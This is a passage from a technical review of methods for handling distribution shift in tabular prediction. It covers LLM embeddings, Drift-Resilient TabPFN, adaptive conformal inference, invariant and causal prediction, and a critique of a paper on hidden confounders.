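A small number of target outcomes can help a lot if the model already has useful features. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried to get such features from a language model. They wrote each row of a census table as sentences such as "The age is 40" and used the language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from the embedding. The embedding is meant to add information from the language model's training about jobs, places and people that the table leaves out, because missing features are a likely cause of conditional shift.

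The tests covered 7,650 transfers of a model from one US state or territory to another, 2,550 for each of three outcomes: income, change of address and public health insurance. Each network trained on 20,000 records from the source. It then received 32 labelled records from the target for choosing its settings and, in some versions, another 32 for fine-tuning (further training).

| Outcome | Best method without fine-tuning | Best method with fine-tuning |
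|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% of moves | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The table shows how often the network with embeddings did better than every method that used the original features. It counts only moves in which the best method led by more than one percentage point, and it doesn't give the size of the lead.

For health insurance, fine-tuning raised the average macro F1, which gives both outcomes equal weight, by 1.2 points across all moves and by 5.4 points across the 500 with the strongest conditional shift. In those 500 moves, the network with embeddings alone did worse than one using the original features, but after fine-tuning it beat XGBoost by 2.2 points.

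This comparison favours the fine-tuned network, because both models had 32 target records for choosing settings but only the network had another 32 to learn from. Zeng and colleagues partly address this by also testing the network with embeddings with all 64 records used only for choosing settings. Fine-tuning on half of them was clearly better for health insurance and change of address, but hardly better for income. Thirty-two records can correct a model that is already close, but they are far too few to learn a new dependence from scratch, since even an average of 32 yes-or-no outcomes can have a standard error of 9 percentage points.

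### Training a model to expect change

Another approach is to train a model on many examples of change before it sees the real data. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) adapts TabPFN, a model that learns from millions of artificial tables how to predict from example rows without being retrained.

A program generates a random structural causal model for each table. A second random causal model takes the date as its input and changes the strength of a few causal links in the first model over time. The program draws rows from the changing model, with some variables as features and one as the outcome. TabPFN receives the earlier rows with their dates and outcomes, and is trained to predict the outcomes of later rows. After about 30 million tables, it has learned which patterns of change tend to continue in simulated data.

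A feature's effect on the outcome might be 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in four successive years. A linear model fitted to all four years would estimate the effect at about 0.7. A model that has learned to continue trends could use 0.2 for the fifth year, which is right if the decline continues but worse than 0.7 if the effect returns to 1.0.

| Later data | Strongest other method | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
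|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8 artificial datasets | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy, 10 real datasets | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| AUC, 8 artificial datasets | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| AUC, 10 real datasets | 0.820 | 0.822 |

The gain on real data is much smaller, and the difference in AUC could easily be due to chance. Helli and colleagues suggest that the artificial datasets had stronger shifts on average and that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. Real changes may also not resemble the simulated ones. The model's probabilities were still better calibrated on later real data, with an average calibration error of 0.062 instead of 0.083. The model took about 11 seconds per dataset for training and prediction, but it can't handle very large tables.

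In 2025, Cai and Ye followed with a lighter method that works with many kinds of neural network. They found that an ordinary network trained on insurance data with weekly and yearly cycles had learned to distinguish weekdays from weekends but little else about time. Adding the date as a plain number slightly reduced performance on average. They instead added waves of the form sin(2πkt/P) and cos(2πkt/P), where t is the time, k is a whole number and P is the length of a day, week, month or year. These let the network learn a different rule for each part of a cycle. Performance improved by an average of 0.54% across three networks, though one of them gained almost nothing. Because the waves only represent repeating patterns, they don't help with new events such as a new tax or a first recession.

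### Adjusting the uncertainty

A model that can't keep its predictions accurate can at least include a margin of error, such as predicting that a hospital patient will recover in 30 days, give or take 10. Conformal prediction sets this margin from past errors. If 90% of past predictions were within 10 days of the truth, an interval of ±10 days should contain about 90% of new outcomes. This assumes that the order of the cases carries no information, which is false when the dependence drifts.

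Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove this assumption by continually adjusting one number. Let α be the share of outcomes that the hospital is willing to miss, and α_t the level it uses to set the interval for patient t. The interval covers a share 1 − α_t of past errors. After each outcome, the update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The level stays the same on average only if one outcome in ten is missed.

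The guarantee follows from adding up the updates for T patients:

average of err_t − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

If α_t falls below 0, the interval includes every possible outcome, so α_t rises again. If α_t goes above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. α_t therefore stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the hospital starts at α_1 = 0.1, its intervals will miss at most about 11.1% of outcomes over 1,000 patients and 10.1% over 10,000, however the data change.

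This guarantee covers only the long-run average. If one patient in ten is old, the intervals could miss every old patient and no young ones and still meet the target. They could also miss many patients in a row just after a change. A useless method can satisfy the guarantee by giving nine patients in ten an interval that includes every possible outcome and the tenth an empty one. In practice, how useful the intervals are depends on the underlying model. Gibbs and Candès found that their method performed well on two real datasets with clear shifts.

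Choosing γ involves the same compromise as FLORA's window. A large γ widens the intervals quickly after a change but also makes them swing after a few chance misses. The method needs the outcomes, so a bank with two-year loans would widen its intervals two years late.

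## Looking for relationships that do not change

Adapting a model usually requires recent outcomes, which may arrive late or never. Another approach is to train on data from several places or periods, called environments, and keep only the relationships that hold in all of them. A rule built this way is called an invariant predictor. Researchers hope that a relationship that has held across several environments will also hold in a new one.

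### The case for causes

A network trained on photos of wolves in snow and huskies without snow may learn to associate snow with wolves, and then misclassify a husky in snow. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why models fail in new places. The link between snow and wolves depends on where people took the photos, while the animal's appearance determines the right label everywhere.

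*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) argues that a causal model's predictions remain valid when someone intervenes on the features or changes the whole experimental setting. If a toxin causes an illness through a fixed mechanism, a rule that predicts the illness from exposure to the toxin still works when different people are exposed or when hospitals change their tests. The rule fails when the mechanism itself changes, which is target drift in the causal taxonomy described earlier.

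Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for images. They assume that core factors, such as the animal's shape, determine the label in the same way everywhere, while their correlation with other factors, such as the background, can change. A model that ignores the other factors and has the lowest possible error on the source is also optimal on the target if every core factor in the target also occurs in the source. The theorem therefore applies to a husky on a beach, but not to a breed that looks unlike anything in the training photos.

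### Four ways to use several environments

Suppose two hospitals record patients' exposure to a toxin, the severity of their illness and a test reading:

severity = exposure + U

reading = severity + V + offset.

U and V are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The offset is 0 at hospital A and 2 at hospital B, which has a different machine. Exposure has mean 0 at both hospitals, but its variance is 1 at A and 4 at B. Hospital A supplies 90% of the records. The model predicts severity from exposure and the reading, without knowing which hospital a patient is in.

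Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, tests every subset S of the features. A subset passes if P(Y|X_S) is the same in every environment, and the method returns the features that all passing subsets share:

S* = ∩ {S : P_e(Y|X_S) is the same for all environments e}.

In the example, the only subset that passes is exposure alone. With no features, severity has a variance of 2 at A and 5 at B. With the reading alone, the best slope is 2/3 at A and 5/6 at B. With both features, the best intercept is 0 at A and −1 at B. If exposure had varied equally in both hospitals, the empty subset would have passed too, and the method would have returned no features.

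Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, suits photos better, because single pixels aren't causes of anything. It learns a representation φ of the features and a rule f that uses it:

minimise Σ_e R_e(f∘φ), where f must be the best rule on φ(X) in every environment at once.

R_e is the expected error in environment e. The method has to drop the reading here too, because any linear representation that includes it needs a different intercept in each hospital.

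Anchor regression, a 2021 method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, is a compromise. Let r be the model's error on one patient and r̄_e its average error in that patient's hospital. The method minimises

E[(r − r̄_e)²] + γE[r̄_e²].

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ increases the penalty on errors that differ systematically between hospitals. In the example, γ = 25 gives the lowest possible worst-case error for offsets up to 3 away from the average of 0.2.

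Worst-case training chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions and minimises the largest error on any of them:

minimise max R_Q(f) over all Q in 𝒬.

If 𝒬 contains the two hospitals, worst-case training also protects the rule against any new mixture of their patients, because the average of two errors can't exceed the larger one. A related method, V-REx, minimises Σ_e R_e + β × Var(R_e). When β is very large, it gives the same rule here as worst-case training. That rule has equal error in the two hospitals but still uses the reading, so equal errors don't show that a relationship is invariant.

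The table gives the squared error of each rule at the two training hospitals and at two new ones.

| Method | Weight on reading | Hospital A | Hospital B | New, offset 1 | New, offset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.42 | 0.52 | 1.09 | 0.63 | 3.10 |
| Worst-case training | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 25 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Exposure only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

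The rule that uses only the cause has the same error at every offset, but that error is high. Ordinary training has a lower error for any offset between about −1.5 and 1.8. Whether the invariant rule is the better choice therefore depends on how large the next shift will be, which can't be learned from the training data.

### What happened on real tables

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested whether models that use only the causes of an outcome work better in new environments. They compared these models with models that use all available features on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, the models using all features were more accurate in both the training environment and the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new environment. Specialised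 causal methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features, and algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that worked no better.

Earlier results in image research were similarly disappointing. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) and later studies, which found that specialised methods don't consistently beat ordinary training when researchers choose settings for both fairly. However, methods that average several models, or several stages of one model's training, do clearly better.

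Vuong and colleagues blame the small number of training environments. With only a few environments, nobody can verify that a relationship will hold elsewhere, and a method that enforces similarity may discard information about the causes. Some methods make the learned features follow the same distribution in every environment. In the hospital example, exposure has the same effect in both places but varies more at B, so these methods would remove some information about exposure.

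### Are hidden confounders to blame?

Reddy and colleagues (May 2025) offer a different explanation. A cause has a stable relationship with the outcome only if no hidden variable that influences both is changing, as the treatment example showed. If hidden confounders differ between places, even a model that uses only causes learns a relationship that changes from place to place. Features that aren't causes may then help by carrying information about the confounders.

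To test this, they used tasks from the TableShift benchmark and sorted the features the way Nastl and Hardt did. The middle column adds features that plausibly cause the outcome but might also be affected by it.

| Average target accuracy | Clear causes | Plausible causes added | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
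| Worst-case training | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Using only the clear causes lowers the accuracy of boosted trees by 7.1 points on target data and 4.0 on source data. Nearly all of the drop on target data comes from leaving out plausible causes. Adding the remaining features to these two groups raises accuracy by only 0.3 points, and for three of the five methods it slightly lowers accuracy. The experiment shows that a short list of undisputed causes is a poor basis for prediction, but it gives much less evidence about whether non-causal features help.

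The benchmarks also contain few effects of the outcome, the unstable features that invariance is meant to guard against, so dropping them can't help much. Reddy and colleagues found that the features cause the outcome in 11 of the 16 tasks, and that the other five have far fewer effects of the outcome than causes. However, in simulations with 50 features, ordinary methods generally performed well even when many of the features were effects of the outcome, though no method was always best.

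### Problems with the explanation

Reddy and colleagues' main evidence for hidden confounders is a table of how much each distribution differs between environments. They measure conditional shift by I(Y;E|X), the information that the environment E gives about the outcome Y once the features X are known. They report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of eight datasets. These values can't be right, because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information, as Reddy and colleagues state in their appendix.

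The other columns of that table suggest how far off the values are. As in Oda's test for drift, the total information about the environment can be divided in two ways:

I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y).

For hospital readmissions, the other three figures are 0.097, 0.068 and 0.107, so I(Y;E|X) should be about 0.08 instead of 2.03. Across the eight datasets, the same calculation gives values from 0.02 to 0.42. The most likely explanation is a bias in the estimator. The datasets may still contain conditional shift, but the table is poor evidence of how much. Even a correct value would not show that a hidden confounder caused the shift, since a change in the outcome's own mechanism would look the same. The paper relies on the language model GPT-4o for its list of possible confounders.

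There is also a problem with the central theorem. It concerns how much a prediction Ŷ reveals about the outcome when a hidden confounder shifts:

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ),

where φ is the model's representation of the features. The first term on the right is what the features reveal about the outcome within each environment, and the second is what the prediction leaves unused. Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one.

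When the features cause the outcome, the proof needs two inequalities:

I(φ;E|Y) ≥ I(φ;E) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|φ).

But the identity above, with φ in place of X, gives

I(φ;E|Y) − I(φ;E) = I(Y;E|φ) − I(Y;E).

The first inequality implies that this difference is at least zero, and the second implies that it is at most zero. Both can hold only if the difference is exactly zero, but it need not be zero when there is a hidden confounder. The proof for features that are effects of the outcome has the same problem, with the inequalities reversed.

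Suppose half the patients at each of two equally large clinics carry a gene variant. Because of a hidden difference between the clinics, exactly the carriers are ill at one and exactly the non-carriers at the other. Within each clinic, the variant predicts the outcome perfectly. By the theorem, a model that predicts from the variant should therefore have 1 bit of information about the outcome, but it has none because its inputs don't include which clinic a patient attends. (The hidden difference here affects only the outcome, but letting it influence the variant slightly would barely change these numbers.) Relationships specific to an environment are useful only if the model's inputs identify the environment.

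The comparison of methods is also weak because the accuracies in the table are averages over five random choices of settings, which puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage. V-REx was only 59.7% accurate even on source data with all features. Reddy and colleagues also tuned three methods, not including boosted trees, on five datasets. After tuning, the ordinary network reached 80.9% on target data, worst-case training 79.6% and invariant risk minimisation 65.5%. On three of the five datasets, invariant risk minimisation had the same accuracy to two decimal places for every random seed, as if it gave everyone the same answer. If so, the training failed, and the result tells us little about whether invariant relationships exist.

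These problems remain in later material. *When Shifts Happen*, the slides by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues for the 2026 conference version, repeats the inequalities, theorem and accuracies. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Reddy et al., 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues that boosted trees do well because they implicitly identify suitable environments.

The advantage of using more features doesn't depend on the theorem, since Nastl and Hardt found it in all 16 tasks. The basic point about confounders doesn't depend on the theorem either. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula as the lender's example, with P(Y|X) as an average over hidden values. It remains unclear how much confounders contribute to the poor performance of invariant methods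 on real data.

### The reply from the side of invariance

Some researchers who work on invariance agree that ordinary training often wins on realistic benchmarks. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (June 2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues give two reasons: the source data usually can't identify the invariant features, and a rule restricted to those features may predict poorly on a particular target. They study whether a few labelled cases from the target can solve both problems.

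Their example has two causes of skin cancer and two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise.

All noise has a variance of 1. In the target domain, the first symptom's offset and the averages of both causes each shift by t, while the second symptom's relationship with the disease does not change.

| Features used | Squared error on target | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
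| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| First cause only | 2 + t² | 3 | 11 |

An invariant rule can therefore use features that are not causes, and adding the stable symptom halves the error. The rule with all four features still has the lowest error for shifts below about 1.2, and it beats the rule with only the causes for shifts up to about 2.4. On benchmarks with moderate shifts, using all the features would therefore work better than using only the causes, even if the causal theory were entirely correct.

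The last row shows a danger of invariant causal prediction. If only the first cause differs between the source environments, the method returns only that cause. A rule based on it works in every source environment but fails on the target because the second cause has changed.

Kostin and colleagues therefore keep a collection of candidate rules, each trained on source data with a different set of features, and use target outcomes to choose among them. Their procedure first discards candidates that differ too much from a rule fitted to the target cases alone. It then combines the remaining candidates, discards any that are far from the combination, and repeats this until nothing changes.

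The number of labels needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference in target error between good and bad candidates. With two candidates and plenty of source data, the procedure needs on the order of 1/Δ labels, plus a minimum that grows with the number of features. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably manage with far fewer. Between the all-features rule and the rule with the stable symptom, Δ is 0.83 at t = 3 but only 0.02 at t = 1.3, so choosing between them at t = 1.3 takes about 40 times as many labels. However, a wrong choice there raises the target error by only 0.02.

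In simulations of this example, eight target labels were enough to get fairly close to the best invariant rule when the shift was large. With four labels and a medium shift, the error was higher than the invariant rule's, and the gap was larger when there were more candidates.

This is a good answer to the complaint that invariance sacrifices accuracy, because the procedure can use all features when the shift is small. But it helps only when some target outcomes are available, and the theory covers only linear rules. The experiments also somewhat support the worry about hidden confounders. When Kostin and colleagues predicted one gene's activity from measurements of nine others, no set of features passed the invariance test, which they attribute to many unobserved variables, so they had to use all 512 possible subsets as candidates. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues,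 2026) directly studies invariance in models with hidden confounding.

### Measuring what is missing

If a dependence changes because a cause is missing from the data, one can measure that cause instead of searching the existing features for a stable relationship. WhyShift did this for workers in Puerto Rico by adding a feature for English proficiency. When the cause is hard to measure, a proxy can remove part of the change.

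How large a part depends on the proxy's noise. Suppose a hidden cause is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every environment, and the outcome equals this cause plus noise. The model has k proxies, each equal to the cause plus independent normal noise with variance s². If the average of the cause moves by δ, the best prediction for an object with the same proxy values moves by

δ × s²/(s² + k).

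With s² = 1 and δ = 2, the best prediction moves by 2 without proxies, by 1 with one proxy and by 0.2 with nine. The squared error from keeping the old rule falls from 4 to 1 to 0.04. Simulations by Reddy and colleagues followed this pattern, and the error also fell when they made a single proxy less noisy. If the proxies share an error, for example because they all come from one faulty survey, adding more of them stops helping.

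Reddy and colleagues state that adding an informative feature always reduces conditional shift, but their proof relies on a step that they say "usually" holds. A new feature can also increase the shift. In the hospital example, severity had a stable relationship with exposure, but adding the test reading made the best rule differ between hospitals. Their statement excludes features that are effects of the outcome, such as this reading, but a proxy for a hidden cause can also have an offset that varies from place to place.

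A proxy works best when it is measured the same way everywhere and reveals something about the hidden cause that the other features don't. The target's hidden values should also have occurred in the training data, which is a requirement of Prashant and colleagues' method, where a separate expert is trained for each value of the confounder. Reddy and colleagues found that proxies still helped in simulations with little overlap, but predictions for an unfamiliar hidden value are reliable only if the learned pattern happens to hold there too. No proxy helps if the hidden cause has stayed the same but its effect on the outcome has changed.

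Accuracy on source data is a poor guide to which features to collect, as we saw with English proficiency in California. A developer with labelled data from two or more environments can instead fit a separate rule in each and check whether adding a candidate feature makes the rules more similar. This works only if the hidden cause differs between the environments. If people in two states spoke English equally well, comparing the rules for those states would not reveal that English proficiency matters.
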